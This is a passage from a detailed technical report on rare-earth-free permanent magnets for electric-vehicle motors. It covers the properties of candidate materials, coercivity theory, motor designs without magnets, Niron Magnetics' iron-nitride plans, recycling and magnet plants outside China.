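American funding now reflects this to some extent. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, has a programme called MAGNITO to develop stronger magnets. Its targets include a solid sample of 1 cm³ and an energy product above 800 kJ/m³, twice that of today's magnets. Snyder, the programme's director, expects the coercivity to reach a quarter of the anisotropy field. If so, a compound with a magnetisation of 2 T would need an anisotropy of about 6.4 MJ/m³, more than Nd2Fe14B has and six times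 as much as Fe3CoB2. An alternative target, a magnetisation above 2.5 T, does not require a permanent magnet. None of the listed targets rules out rare earths.

One of the grants went to the University of Houston and Rice University, as KWBU's *UH, Rice professors receive nearly $3M grant from Department of Energy* (2026) reported on 9 September. Rice University's *Rice brings AI expertise to DOE-backed search for next-generation magnets* gives the amount as $2.9 million over three years. The team will use AI and calculation to choose compounds, mainly borides and carbides, and then make and test them, according to EnergyCapitalHTX's *UH team lands $2.9M DOE grant to develop next-gen magnets with AI*. Iowa State University and Ames National Laboratory have $2.7 million from ARPA-E for a similar project, MAGNUMS, which combines statistical screening with synthesis, according to the laboratory's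 *AI-powered hunt for stronger magnets*. Both teams want to outperform neodymium magnets, which is harder than replacing them in products that could use weaker ones.

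## Laboratory measurements of magnets made without rare earths

Researchers have measured some rare-earth-free magnets for more than seventy years. Two of them, hard ferrites and alnico, are sold commercially, while manganese–bismuth, manganese–aluminium, ordered iron–nickel and iron nitride are still mostly laboratory materials. Researchers working on these four often aim for a "gap magnet", stronger than a ferrite but weaker than a neodymium magnet. *Exploring Sintered Fe-(Ce, Nd)-B with High Degree of Cerium Substitution* gives energy products of 240 to 415 kJ/m³ for neodymium magnets and at most 33 kJ/m³ for classic ferrites.

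| Material | Magnetisation, Js | Anisotropy constant (MJ/m³) | Temperature limit | Theoretical limit on energy product (kJ/m³) | Best measured in bulk (kJ/m³) | Measured coercivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnet | 1.61 T | 4.9 | Curie, 315 °C | 516 | 415 | 1.2 to 1.8 T |
| Hard ferrite | 0.48 T | 0.35 | Curie, 473 °C | 46 | 44 | 0.34 T |
| Alnico | 1.40 T | 0.24 to 0.68, from shape | Curie, 937 °C | 390 | about 80 | about 0.12 T |
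| Manganese–bismuth | 0.84 T | about 1 | decomposes, 355 °C | 141 | over 55 | lower than in powder |
| Manganese–aluminium | 0.71 T | about 1.5 | Curie, about 380 °C | 101 | 49 | 0.27 T |
| Ordered iron–nickel | 1.6 T | 0.6 to 1.3 | loses its order, 450 °C | 509 | 47 (pressed pellet) | 0.25 T (powder) |
| Iron nitride, Fe16N2 | about 2.3 T, disputed | 0.44 to 1.9 | decomposes, about 230 °C | about 1,050 | 28 (pressed powder) | 0.25 T |

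The theoretical limit on the energy product is Js²/(4μ0), which assumes a perfect magnet. The magnetisations of the two manganese compounds are calculated from their published limits. The best energy product and the coercivity in a table row don't always come from the same sample.

The higher a rare-earth-free material's theoretical limit on energy product, the smaller the share of it that researchers have reached. Ferrites reach 96% of their limit, manganese–aluminium about half, ordered iron–nickel 9% and iron nitride 3%. The limits differ by a factor of more than 20, but the best bulk magnets all fall between 28 and about 80 kJ/m³. Low coercivity explains much of the shortfall.

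### Why coercivity falls short of the anisotropy field

Reversal in a real magnet starts in a small region, usually where a defect has weakened the anisotropy or where the local opposing field is strongest. The boundary of that region, called a domain wall, then sweeps through the grain. Moving the wall takes far less energy than turning all the grain's atomic moments together, because only the moments inside the wall point in unfavourable directions at any given time. This explains Brown's paradox, the gap between the field at which a real magnet reverses and the higher anisotropy field, at which a crystal would reverse if all its moments turned together.

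A defect such as a grain boundary can start magnetic reversal, but the same defect can also stop it. *Magnetic Materials via High-Pressure Torsion of Powders* (2023) distinguishes magnets with almost no defects, whose coercivity depends on how hard it is to start a reversed region, from magnets with many defects, whose defects hold domain walls in place after reversal has started.

Researchers summarise these effects in the Kronmüller equation,

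Hc = αHa − N_eff Ms

where Ha is the anisotropy field, α allows for defects and misaligned grains, and N_eff allows for the demagnetising fields inside the magnet. *Accurate Machine Learning Predictions of Coercivity in High-Performance Permanent Magnets* (2023) gives values of about 0.37 and 1 for sintered Nd2Fe14B. With all fields in tesla, the coercivity is 0.37 × 7.6 − 1 × 1.61, or 1.2 T, which matches a common commercial grade.

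With the same two values, the calculated coercivity of ordered iron–nickel is negative. Even at an anisotropy constant of 1.3 MJ/m³, its anisotropy field is only 2.0 T, which gives 0.37 × 2.0 − 1 × 1.6 = −0.86 T. Grains like those in a neodymium magnet would start to reverse in the magnet's own field. A compound with high magnetisation and modest anisotropy therefore needs a better microstructure than a neodymium magnet has.

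*Computational Design of the Rare-Earth Reduced Permanent Magnets* (2019) describes simulations of ideal magnets with 40 nm grains and no defects, and concludes that most rare-earth-free magnets cannot be expected to withstand more than 1 T, even with such a good microstructure. The two commercial motor grades discussed earlier withstand about 0.6 T at 180 °C, so a rare-earth-free magnet would have to come unusually close to its ideal to match them.

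Ferrites clearly show how grain size affects coercivity. *Permanent magnets based on hard ferrite ceramics* (Granados-Miralles, Saura-Múzquiz and Andersen, 2023) describes an experiment in which El Shater and colleagues sintered fine barium ferrite powder at two temperatures. At 1,000 °C the particles grew to about 0.5 μm and the coercivity was 0.34 T. At 1,300 °C they grew to 16 μm and the coercivity fell to 0.07 T. But the higher temperature also produces a denser magnet with a higher remanence, so makers have to compromise between coercivity and remanence.

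Grain alignment mainly affects remanence. Grains that point in random directions keep about half of the saturation magnetisation when the field is removed, and halving the magnetisation cuts the energy product to about a quarter. Mass-produced ferrites with unaligned grains reach around 10 kJ/m³, while aligned ones reach 33 to 42 kJ/m³.

The material between the grains also affects α. In the simulations in *Searching the weakest link* (2018), replacing a non-magnetic boundary layer with a weakly magnetic one roughly halved α.

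### Hard ferrites and alnico

Hard ferrites are oxides of iron and either strontium or barium (SrFe12O19 and BaFe12O19). Their hexagonal crystals have one easy axis and enough anisotropy for a hardness parameter of about 1.4, nearly as high as that of Nd2Fe14B. A designer can therefore make them in almost any shape, as Tozman (2024) points out in a lecture on magnet families. Their magnetisation is low because much of the crystal is oxygen and the moments of eight of the twelve iron atoms point opposite to those of the other four.

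Researchers at Philips developed these magnets in the 1950s, and by 2013 ferrites made up 85% of all permanent magnets by weight, according to Granados-Miralles and colleagues. Manufacture is cheap and well understood. The best commercial grades, which contain additions such as lanthanum or cobalt, reach 44 kJ/m³, so better processing has almost nothing left to gain. (Lanthanum is itself a rare earth, though a plentiful one.)

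Alnico is an alloy of iron, aluminium, nickel and cobalt. Heat treatment in a magnetic field separates it into aligned needles rich in iron and cobalt, with a weakly magnetic alloy between them. The shape of the needles gives the magnet its anisotropy. Granados-Miralles and colleagues list an anisotropy of 0.68 MJ/m³ for the grade alnico 5, but *Magnetocrystalline anisotropy of FeNi and FeCo along the Bain path* (2025) lists 0.32, and 0.24 to 0.26 for two other grades. The lower figure for alnico 5 is more plausible, because the shape anisotropy of a needle with a magnetisation of 1.40 T cannot exceed 0.39 MJ/m³.

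Alnico withstands heat very well, but its coercivity is low. Ames Laboratory's *High-performance critical-element-free permanent magnets* treats 0.12 T as typical. When the coercivity is less than half the magnetisation, the highest possible energy product is no longer Js²/(4μ0) but

(BH)max = Hc(Js − μ0Hc)

For alnico, this gives about 120 kJ/m³ instead of 390 kJ/m³, and the best grades reach roughly 80 kJ/m³. In an electric-vehicle motor, the field from the coils would demagnetise alnico long before its energy product became the limiting factor. Alnico also needs cobalt, which has supply problems.

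### Manganese–bismuth and manganese–aluminium

Manganese–bismuth (MnBi) has a coercivity that rises with temperature, an unusual advantage for motors. Its crystals are hexagonal and strongly anisotropic. *Microstructure and coupling mechanisms in MnBi–FeSiB nanocomposites obtained by spark plasma sintering* reports that a thin film with aligned crystals reached an energy product of 130 kJ/m³, close to the theoretical limit.

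Solid MnBi magnets are weaker than MnBi powder. *Effects of Mg and Sb Substitution on the Magnetic Properties* reports energy products of over 72 kJ/m³ for powder and over 56 kJ/m³ for bulk magnets, and attributes the loss to a drop in coercivity when the powder is pressed. Hot sintering can't reverse the loss, because the magnetic form of MnBi breaks down above 355 °C. Pure MnBi is also difficult to make, since manganese separates from the molten mixture as it cools. Researchers have tried adding gallium, tin, carbon and table salt to keep the coercivity high. Even a perfect MnBi magnet would have only about a third of the energy product of a common neodymium grade.

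Manganese–aluminium has a tetragonal crystal in which layers of the two metals alternate. This form is metastable, meaning it tends to turn into other compounds when heated, so makers usually add a little carbon to stabilise it. The best sample in *Life Cycle Assessment of Rare Earth Elements-Free Permanent Magnet Alternatives* reached 49 kJ/m³ with a coercivity of 0.27 T. Its makers cast and annealed the alloy, then forced it through a die while hot, which aligns the crystals.

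High magnetisation and high coercivity are difficult to achieve in the same magnet. Grinding the alloy raises its coercivity but damages the crystal order that produces its magnetisation. Some defects also lower the coercivity. *Computational Design of the Rare-Earth Reduced Permanent Magnets* names twins, where the crystal continues as its own mirror image, and antiphase boundaries, where the sequence of layers shifts by one layer.

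### Ordered iron–nickel

The layered form of iron–nickel occurs naturally in meteorites as the mineral tetrataenite. It has nearly the same magnetisation as Nd2Fe14B and contains only common metals. *Massive transformation in FeNi nanopowders with nanotwin-assisted nitridation* gives its anisotropy as 0.6 to 1.3 MJ/m³.

Tetrataenite, the layered iron-nickel alloy found in meteorites, forms extremely slowly in nature because its layers develop only below about 320 °C, where iron and nickel atoms hardly move. Lewis and Stamenov (2023), in *Accelerating Nature*, report that the meteorites cooled at 0.2 to 10,000 degrees per million years. They tried to speed up the process by heating alloy strips for six weeks while stretching them in a magnetic field. About 20% of the material (±10 percentage points) became ordered, but the order was poor. They detected no anisotropy above their threshold of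 about 1 kJ/m³, which is roughly a thousandth of what a magnet would need.

*Synthesis of single-phase L10-FeNi magnet powder by nitrogen insertion and topotactic extraction* (Goto, Kura and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to avoid the slow ordering of iron and nickel into layers. The team, from the car-parts maker Denso and several Japanese universities, heated iron–nickel nanoparticles in ammonia at 300 °C. Nitrogen entered the metal and formed FeNiN, a compound with alternating layers of iron and nickel. They then removed the nitrogen with hydrogen, which left the layers in place.

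They measured the result with the order parameter

S = 2p − 1

where p is the share of iron sites that iron atoms occupy. A random alloy has p = 0.5 and S = 0, and perfect layers have S = 1. The powder reached 0.71, so about 86% of the iron sites were correct. Its coercivity rose from 0.02 to 0.18 T. Goto and colleagues blame the modest result on particles that had fused together and pointed in random directions. The ordered structure survives at 400 °C but is lost at 450 °C, which rules out ordinary sintering.

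Ames Laboratory combined this nitrogen method with intensive milling and obtained 0.25 T in powder and 47 kJ/m³ in a pressed pellet. That is slightly above the best ferrites, but the laboratory's next goal was to make just 1 to 10 g.

It is also hard to tell whether a sample contains tetrataenite. X-rays scatter almost equally from iron and nickel, so even perfect layers produce an extra signal only 0.3% as strong as the main one. In 2022 researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere reported that tetrataenite formed directly in iron–nickel alloys cast with added phosphorus. Lindsay Greer's laboratory at Cambridge later could not repeat the result and traced the mistake to how the samples were prepared. In *Reinterpretation of Report of Tetrataenite in Bulk Alloy Castings*, Twitchett‐Harrison, Panagiotopoulos and Lampronti attribute some of the supposed tetrataenite signals to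 surface oxide and others to an iron–nickel phosphide.

The journal retracted the paper on 18 December 2024, but Retraction Watch's *‘Cosmic magnet’ study retracted after cleaning agent wipes away results* (2025) reported three further citations by October 2025. A program that copies data from articles would copy retracted results along with sound ones. NEMAD's users could at least check each entry's DOI against lists of retractions.

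Lewis and Stamenov cite an anisotropy of 7 kJ/m³ for a thin film with an order parameter of 0.48, while Goto and colleagues cite 0.7 MJ/m³, a hundred times as much, for a film with an order parameter of 0.5. Both values probably refer to the same film, and a unit conversion error would explain the difference. The higher value fits the other measurements.

### Iron nitride: from a compound to a magnet

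Iron nitride, α″-Fe16N2, is iron with one nitrogen atom for every eight iron atoms. The nitrogen atoms fill gaps in the crystal in a regular pattern and stretch it by about 10% along one axis, which becomes the easy axis of magnetization. K. H. Jack discovered the compound in 1951.

For two decades, the iron nitride Fe16N2 attracted little interest as a magnet. In 1972 a Japanese team reported that its magnetisation was about 18% higher than that of the best iron–cobalt alloy, which no simple magnetic theory of iron could explain. Others tried to repeat the measurement and got widely different results. Two symposia in the 1990s failed to settle the matter, and most magnetism researchers dropped the subject, according to *Environment-friendly bulk Fe16N2 permanent magnet* (2020).

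The confusion arose mainly because nobody could produce much pure Fe16N2. *Effects of alloying and strain on the magnetic properties of Fe16N2* (2013) describes the original method, which is to cool nitrogen-rich iron abruptly and then warm it gently so that the nitrogen atoms settle into an ordered pattern. Too little heat leaves the atoms disordered, but near 230 °C the compound breaks up into iron and another nitride, Fe4N. Most samples were therefore mixtures, and researchers had to estimate how much of the magnetism came from Fe16N2.

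Thin films can be purer, but their magnetization is harder to measure accurately. A magnetometer measures a sample's total moment, which the experimenter divides by the volume to get the magnetization. For a film tens of nanometres thick, a small error in the thickness changes the result. The film is also often grown on an iron layer, which adds its own moment to the total.

Ji, Lauter and colleagues (2012), in *Direct Observation of Giant Saturation Magnetization in Fe16N2*, used neutrons to measure magnetisation without having to know the film's volume. Neutrons behave like tiny magnets, and how strongly they reflect from a film depends on whether they point with or against its magnetisation. The team used this difference to calculate the magnetisation at each depth. A plain iron film gave the expected value. The nitride films gave up to 3.1 T, and the value rose with longer annealing,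 as expected if nitrogen order is the cause. However, the crystals in these films were about 10% wider than normal in the plane of the film, so the result may not apply to unstrained material.

In *Magnetic structure of Fe16N2 determined by polarized neutron diffraction on thin-film samples* (Hang, Matsuda and colleagues, 2020), the same Minnesota group examined unstrained films and compared earlier measurements:

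| Sample | Saturation magnetisation |
|---|---|
| Best iron–cobalt alloy, for comparison | about 2.4 T |
| Films grown by molecular-beam epitaxy, a very slow and clean method | 2.8 to 3.0 T |
| Strained films (Ji and colleagues) | up to 3.1 T |
| Unstrained films, calculated from neutron diffraction (Hang and colleagues) | 2.8 T |
| Similar unstrained films, from the group's earlier report | 2.3 T |
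| Films in three other reports | 2.2 to 2.4 T |
| Powder and foil with 40% Fe16N2 | 2.1 to 2.5 T |
| Nanoparticle powder, from neutron diffraction | 1.7 T |

Hang and colleagues consider the powder result anomalously low and wonder whether powders and films are the same material. But their own 2.8 T relies on fitting the moments of three kinds of iron atom to six measurements, and the fit depends on the electric charge they assume for each kind. The group had earlier reported only 2.3 T for films grown in the same way.

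Theory doesn't settle the question either. Stoeckl, Swatek and Wang (2026), in *Van Hove singularity and phase instability*, added a correction for interactions between electrons to the standard calculation and varied its strength. The calculated magnetisation never rose above about 2.3 T, but the anisotropy ranged from −1.7 to +3.9 MJ/m³ depending on the correction. Jian-Ping Wang, a co-author of this paper and of the two neutron studies, has disclosed a stake in a company commercialising iron nitride.

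As of 2026, the very high values remain possible for some thin films but have little support in the powders manufacturers would use to make magnets. For bulk material, 2.2 to 2.4 T seems more likely, which is close to the value for iron–cobalt and still far above that for Nd2Fe14B.

For motors, the anisotropy matters more than this dispute. With a magnetisation of 2.3 T and an anisotropy constant of 1 MJ/m³, the hardness parameter is 0.49 and the anisotropy field is 1.1 T. The magnet would need a coercivity of 1.15 T to deliver its full energy product, which is more than its anisotropy field. A higher magnetisation would make the problem worse. By Coey's rule of thumb, years of development might give a coercivity of 0.2 to 0.3 T. If the highest measured anisotropy, 1.9 MJ/m³, is right, the same rule gives 0.4 to 0.6 T.

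Pressed iron nitride powder has already reached a coercivity of 0.25 T. Its energy product is only 28 kJ/m³ because it keeps just a third of its magnetisation when the magnetising field is removed. A dense magnet with perfectly aligned grains and the same coercivity could in theory reach about 400 kJ/m³, as much as a common neodymium grade. However, it would have to be long and thin, and a total opposing field of 0.25 T would still demagnetise it, so it would not suit today's motors despite its high energy product.

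Makers also have to turn Fe16N2 powder into a solid block without destroying the compound. *Synthesis of Fe16N2 compound Free-Standing Foils with 20 MGOe Magnetic Energy Product* reports an energy product of about 160 kJ/m³ in foils made by firing nitrogen ions into iron, but the ions penetrate only a thin layer. *Microstructural and Magnetic Evolution of α″-Fe16N2 Bulk Magnets* (2025) describes attempts to consolidate the powder by spark plasma sintering, which combines pressure with brief heating by an electric current.

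The 2020 review *Environment-friendly bulk Fe16N2 permanent magnet* recommends iron nitride for uses below 150 °C that do not need high coercivity. Iron nitride's coercivity hardly changes between 27 and 152 °C, an advantage over neodymium magnets. *Progress and Prospect of Sm-Fe-N Magnets* (2025) concludes that neither iron nitride nor ordered iron–nickel can replace neodymium magnets, because their coercivity is too low. A factory for commercial production is nevertheless under construction in Sartell, Minnesota, where builders raised the steel frame in September 2026, according to Niron Magnetics' *News & Press*.

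### Which of these obstacles a database could ease

None of the six materials falls short because of its Curie temperature, the property that NEMAD's models predict best. The decomposition temperatures of MnBi and Fe16N2 do cause problems, as does the temperature at which iron–nickel loses its layered structure, but NEMAD has no field for either. Bae, Park and Kwon (2025), in *Rare‐Earth‐Free Iron‐Based Permanent Magnets*, likewise attribute the gap between calculation and experiment to unstable compounds, grain size and processing.

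A database of compositions could still help with stability. Adding a little of a third element sometimes keeps a compound from decomposing, as carbon does in manganese–aluminium. A researcher could search NEMAD for the elements others have added to MnBi or Fe16N2 and see how each changed the Curie temperature and magnetisation. This would narrow down which additions to test, although the entries would not show which samples had decomposed.

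Composition alone is a poor guide to a magnet's coercivity. *Life Cycle Assessment of Rare Earth Elements-Free Permanent Magnet Alternatives* lists two magnets with the same formula, Mn53.5Al44.5C2. One, made by ball milling and hot pressing, has a coercivity of 0.33 T, and the other, made with microwave sintering, has 0.11 T. The hot-extruded magnet differs from both by only half a percentage point of manganese and aluminium, yet its energy product of 49 kJ/m³ is ten times theirs.

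To learn from such differences, a model would need each sample's furnace temperature and time, pressure, grain size, alignment and density, as well as the composition of the layer between the grains. Authors often report the first few in their methods sections, and a language model given the whole article could extract them along with the magnetic properties. Grain size and boundary layers are harder to extract because authors often show them only in microscope images, which the 2024 version of NEMAD did not process.

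## Motors and factories: other ways to use fewer Chinese rare earths

Carmakers can already use fewer Chinese rare earths without a new magnetic compound. Permanent-magnet motors drive 80 to 90% of new electric vehicles, and the rest use motors without permanent magnets. Magnet makers have also reduced the dysprosium in neodymium magnets, and several plants outside China have begun producing these magnets. Any magnet that researchers find with NEMAD would have to compete with these alternatives.

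### Motors without permanent magnets

A motor with magnets inside its rotor produces a torque of

T = (3/2)p[λi_q + (L_d − L_q)i_d i_q]

Here p is the number of pairs of magnetic poles and λ is the magnets' flux through the stator coils. The controller divides the stator current into i_d, whose field lies along the rotor's magnetic axis, and i_q, whose field lies across it. The inductances L_d and L_q measure how easily flux passes through the rotor in those two directions. The first term is the magnet torque and the second is the reluctance torque. Without magnets, λ is zero, and the designer has to magnetise the rotor another way or rely on reluctance torque.

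A wound-rotor motor uses an electromagnet in place of permanent magnets. Direct current flows through copper coils on the rotor, usually supplied through sliding contacts called brushes. At motorway speeds the controller can reduce this current, whereas in a permanent-magnet motor it has to use stator current to oppose the magnets. The drawbacks are the extra copper, the space for the brushes and the heat in the rotor, which is hard to cool. BMW uses such motors in the i4 and iX, Renault in the Mégane E-Tech and Nissan in the Ariya.

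An induction motor needs no electrical connection to the rotor, which contains bars of copper or aluminium joined at their ends. The rotor turns slightly slower than the stator's field, so the field keeps sweeping past the bars and drives a current through them. That current magnetises the rotor. The relative difference in speed is the slip:

s = (n_field − n_rotor)/n_field

If an induction motor's magnetic field turns at 6,000 revolutions a minute and its rotor at 5,880, the slip is 2%, and 2% of the power that reaches the rotor heats the bars instead of driving the wheels. The original Tesla Model S and the Audi e-tron used only induction motors. Dual-motor versions of the Tesla Model 3 have one on the front axle, where it causes little drag when it is not in use.

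In a reluctance motor, slots in the rotor's steel let magnetic flux pass more easily in one direction than in another, and the rotor turns to align its easy direction with the field. The rotor is cheap and tough, but the motor tends to be noisy and needs more current for the same torque, which requires a larger inverter. No mass-produced car appears to use one as its only motor, but carmakers do use reluctance torque to save magnet material. Toyota cut the magnets in the Prius motor from 1.2 kg in 2004 to about 0.5 kg in 2017, partly in this way.

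Motors without magnets are usually heavier and a few percentage points less efficient, especially in town traffic. If a car with a 60 kWh battery uses 3% more energy, the carmaker has to add 1.8 kWh of battery capacity to keep the same range. At around $100 per kWh, this costs about $180, roughly what the magnets would have cost.

Magnets nevertheless make up a large part of a motor's cost. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) lists 2025 goals of 100 kW of peak power, 50 kW per litre and $3.30 per kW. A motor that met all three would take up two litres and cost $330, and magnets at $125 would account for more than a third of that cost.

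### Weaker magnets in redesigned motors

Ferrites have a remanence of about 0.4 T, compared with 1.2 T for a modest neodymium grade, so a ferrite rotor needs roughly three times the magnet area for the same flux. Designers fit the extra area by standing the magnets on edge like the spokes of a wheel, so that two magnets feed each pole.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2016) built a ferrite motor that peaked at 103 kW in tests, which the laboratory described as 75% more than a commercial motor of comparable size. The commercial motor must therefore have produced about 59 kW, which is low for an electric car. The laboratory's announcement gives no figures for efficiency or mass. According to ASME's *Magnets Make the Motor*, the design could have been ready for mass production in a year, but ten years later no production car appears to use it. General Motors did use ferrites in the second-generation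 Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid, but only in the smaller of its two motors.

Manganese–bismuth is stronger than ferrite, but it still needs a larger motor. Rallabandi, Ozpineci and Kumar, who work on traction motors, describe a design that produces the same torque as a neodymium motor and costs 32% less, but has 60% more volume and weighs 65% more. They conclude in *How To Build EV Motors Without Rare Earth Elements* (2024) that giving up rare-earth magnets reduces performance, although better design may make up much or even all of the loss.

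Some simulations suggest that a motor can do without rare earths and not lose torque. In *Magnetic Materials and System-Level Evaluation of RE-free Fe₂Ni₂N versus N35 Magnets*, Alam, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled the motor of a 2012 Nissan Leaf with iron–nickel nitride magnets and found the same peak torque, 282 N·m, as with a neodymium grade. But the nitride's properties are theoretical, and they gave it the same remanence as the neodymium magnet. They also assumed a coercivity of 0.957 MA/m, which is almost exactly the remanence divided by μ0, the value for an ideal magnet that an opposing field does not weaken. Because the simulation assumed this ideal behaviour, it could not test resistance to demagnetisation, which is the main weakness of rare-earth-free magnets.

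### Niron Magnetics and its iron nitride

Niron Magnetics, a company in Minneapolis, is closer than anyone else to selling a new rare-earth-free magnet in volume. It was founded in 2013 to commercialise Jian-Ping Wang's research at the University of Minnesota.

Niron Magnetics has published few measurements. Its 2024 slides, *Iron Nitride Permanent Magnets*, report laboratory results of 1 T for remanence and 10 MGOe (80 kJ/m³) for energy product. If one magnet had both values and an ideal, square hysteresis loop, its coercivity would be only about 0.11 T, though it would be higher with a less square loop.

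Niron's chief executive, Jonathan Rowntree, told Panday (2025) in the interview *Our first products in cars will be in speakers and accessory motors* that the remanence of the company's latest magnets was above 1 T. He expected it to reach about 1.4 T, the level of common neodymium magnets, by the time the first factory opens. Niron had earlier told Adamas Intelligence that it aimed to have a 1.5 T magnet for electric-vehicle drivetrains in 2023, a target it missed.

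Rowntree also said that rare-earth magnets lose 30 to 40% of their strength between room temperature and 150 °C. That is roughly right for the energy product of a neodymium magnet, but its remanence falls by only about 15%.

No independent laboratory appears to have published tests of Niron's own magnets. The nearest comparison is the 28 kJ/m³ pressed-powder magnet discussed earlier, which Dirba, Gassmann and colleagues made at the Technical University of Darmstadt and a Fraunhofer institute and described in *Iron nitride Fe16N2*. Their powder was stable up to 190 °C in argon, but in air complete oxidation began at 160 °C. Traction motors reach that temperature, so an iron nitride magnet in one would need a reliable seal against air.

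Rowntree acknowledges that the coercivity is moderate and says that engineers can design motors to suit it. One approach is the variable-flux motor, in which the stator changes the magnetisation of the magnets. A short current pulse weakens them for motorway driving, and an opposite pulse restores them when the driver needs torque. Rowntree claims that this raises efficiency by 1 to 2 percentage points over a typical drive.

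An independent simulation gives this idea some support. In *Potential Analysis of Iron Nitride Magnets in (Hybrid) Variable Flux Machines*, Kesten, Brodatzki and Doppelbauer generated 500 motor designs with iron nitride magnets and 500 with alnico, then compared one of each that produced the same torque, 27 N·m. The iron nitride motor needed 25% less magnet material and produced 14.0 kW, compared with 13.5 kW for the alnico motor. Even at four times the rated current, the iron nitride motor kept more than half of its flux.

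However, they compared iron nitride with alnico, not with neodymium magnets, which should lose almost no magnetisation under such a current. They also could not simulate the pulse that restores iron nitride's magnetisation, because they had no data on how the material regains it. They point out that the magnetic properties usually cited for iron nitride come from nanometre-scale films, not blocks.

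The pilot plant in Minneapolis can make just over 5 tonnes a year, according to MPR News' *Minnesota magnet maker receives federal loan to streamline construction of Sartell facility* (2026). Two larger plants are to follow:

| Plant | Capacity per year | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Sartell, Minnesota | 1,500 tonnes | 2027, with full capacity by 2028 |
| Dothan, Alabama | 10,000 tonnes | 2029 |

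In October 2024 Niron Magnetics still expected the Sartell plant to open in 2026. The company announced the Dothan site on 20 November 2026. *Niron Magnetics announces $1.8B investment in Alabama, creating 700 jobs* (Sell, 2026) puts the investment at $1.8 billion, and the 2029 date comes from *Governor Ivey announces $1.8 billion Niron Magnetics investment* (Alabama Governor's Office, 2026). Rowntree says 10,000 tonnes would meet 20 to 25% of American demand, including the magnets inside imported goods. It would be only 3 or 4% of the world's neodymium magnets by weight, and a tonne of weaker magnets replaces less than a tonne of neodymium ones.

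General Motors, Stellantis, Samsung, Magna and Allison Transmission have invested in Niron, and Honda joined them in September 2026 (Niron Magnetics, 2026). ASPINA, a Japanese motor maker, signed a supply agreement in July. Adamas Intelligence's *Niron, MAHLE and AEM advance rare earth free motor technology* lists small motors and fan blowers among the products ASPINA is developing. The Indian company MATTER is evaluating iron nitride for electric motorcycles, according to Froese's *Rare-earth-free magnets tested in electric motorcycle motors* (2026).

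As of early December 2026, no production car appeared to have iron nitride in its traction motor. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Energy began funding a project to build and test an iron nitride drivetrain, with General Motors and Niron among the partners. E-Mobility Engineering's *Freedom from rare earth magnets?* describes plans for a demonstrator in a Chevrolet Bolt, but no results seem to be public. Stellantis and Niron are developing a variable-flux motor, and S&P Global reports that Oak Ridge and the Illinois Institute of Technology will help with analysis and testing. In March 2026 the department was still proposing to pay Niron to design, build and test motors of this type.

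### Neodymium magnets with less dysprosium and terbium

In 2016, Honda began selling a hybrid version of its Freed minivan with neodymium magnets that contained no dysprosium or terbium. Rowntree's statement to Panday that any magnet for an electric vehicle has to contain both elements today is therefore too strong.

Honda's supplier, Daido Steel, made those magnets by hot deformation. The maker cools molten alloy so fast that its crystals stay tiny, presses the resulting flakes together and squeezes the hot block to flatten and align the grains. The grains are about a tenth as large as those in an ordinary sintered magnet, which helps them resist reversal of their magnetization. In the laboratory, researchers have raised the coercivity of such magnets from 1.0 to 2.6 T by letting a praseodymium–copper alloy seep between the grains. If the coercivity falls by 0.45% of its initial value per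 degree, about 1 T remains at 160 °C, more than the 0.6 T that the commercial motor grades discussed earlier withstand at 180 °C.

These magnets avoid the export licences of April 2025, but they still contain neodymium or praseodymium, most of which China refines.

### Recycling

Recyclers can expose scrapped neodymium magnets to hydrogen, which makes them crumble into powder, then press and sinter the powder into new magnets. The chemistry works well, but old magnets are scarce and hard to collect.

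Electric-vehicle motors accounted for less than 1% of demand for the four magnet elements in 2015, which totaled about 45,000 tonnes. The electric cars sold that year therefore contain less than 450 tonnes, and if they last 15 years, they will be scrapped around 2030. Recycling all of that material would supply less than 6% of the roughly 8,000 tonnes that new electric-vehicle motors needed in 2024. The larger amount in cars sold now will not be available for recycling until about 2040.

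Waste from magnet factories is available sooner, because cutting and grinding often remove a fifth or more of each block. Most of this waste comes from China, where most of the factories are.

### Magnet plants outside China

Japan made most of the 6% of sintered magnets that came from outside China in 2024. Several other plants have started up since then. Their owners gave these capacities in 2025:

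| Plant | Capacity per year |
|---|---|
| MP Materials, Fort Worth, Texas | 1,000 tonnes at first |
| eVAC Magnetics, Sumter, South Carolina | about 2,000 tonnes |
| Neo Performance Materials, Narva, Estonia | 2,000 tonnes at first |

Together that is about 5,000 tonnes, enough for some 1.7 million cars with 3 kg of magnet each, and a tenth of the 50,000 tonnes that Rowntree estimates the United States uses every year. New plants rarely run at full capacity at first. MP Materials plans a second factory, to start in 2028, that would bring its total to 10,000 tonnes.

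A magnet plant reduces dependence on China only if its metal comes from elsewhere. MP Materials mines and separates neodymium and praseodymium in California. Lynas, an Australian company, began separating small amounts of dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025.

These plants make the same kind of magnet that motors already contain, so a carmaker has to qualify a new supplier but not redesign the motor. Switching to any of the rare-earth-free magnets would require a redesign.

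### From discovery to a car part

Sagawa and Croat discovered Nd2Fe14B in 1982. Manufacturers were selling neodymium magnets by the middle of the decade, and General Motors was using them in starter motors a few years later. The first Toyota Prius, mass-produced from 1997, used them in its traction motor. The magnets thus took about five years to reach their first car part and fifteen to reach a traction motor, although part of the longer delay was due to the lack of a market for electric cars.

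Neodymium magnets had an unusually easy start because the first sintered samples already had a useful coercivity. Iron nitride magnets have taken far longer to develop. Jack described the compound in 1951, the US government began funding Wang's magnet work in 2011, and Rowntree expects the first car loudspeakers with iron nitride in late 2027.

Carmakers test a new magnet in three stages. They first check that it performs as the supplier says, then test it in a particular product, and finally test parts from the factory that will supply them. The third stage cannot finish until that factory is running. In November 2025 Niron's drivetrain magnets were still in the first stage. Rowntree puts the design cycle for an electric-vehicle drive at three to five years. If the second stage began in 2026 as planned and the remanence target does not slip again, iron nitride could reach a production traction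 motor between 2029 and 2031.

The wait is longer for a compound that nobody has made into a bulk magnet. An ARPA-E project announced in October 2026 is at that stage. Piotr Kulik, co-founder and chief technology officer of the American magnet maker Vulcan Elements, will lead a three-year search for stronger magnetic materials that need fewer rare earths. EconoTimes' *U.S. Research Project Targets Stronger Magnets With Fewer Rare-Earth Inputs* (2026) reports that the work is part of the MAGNITO programme and will use Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Vulcan gave no award amount or date for a product.

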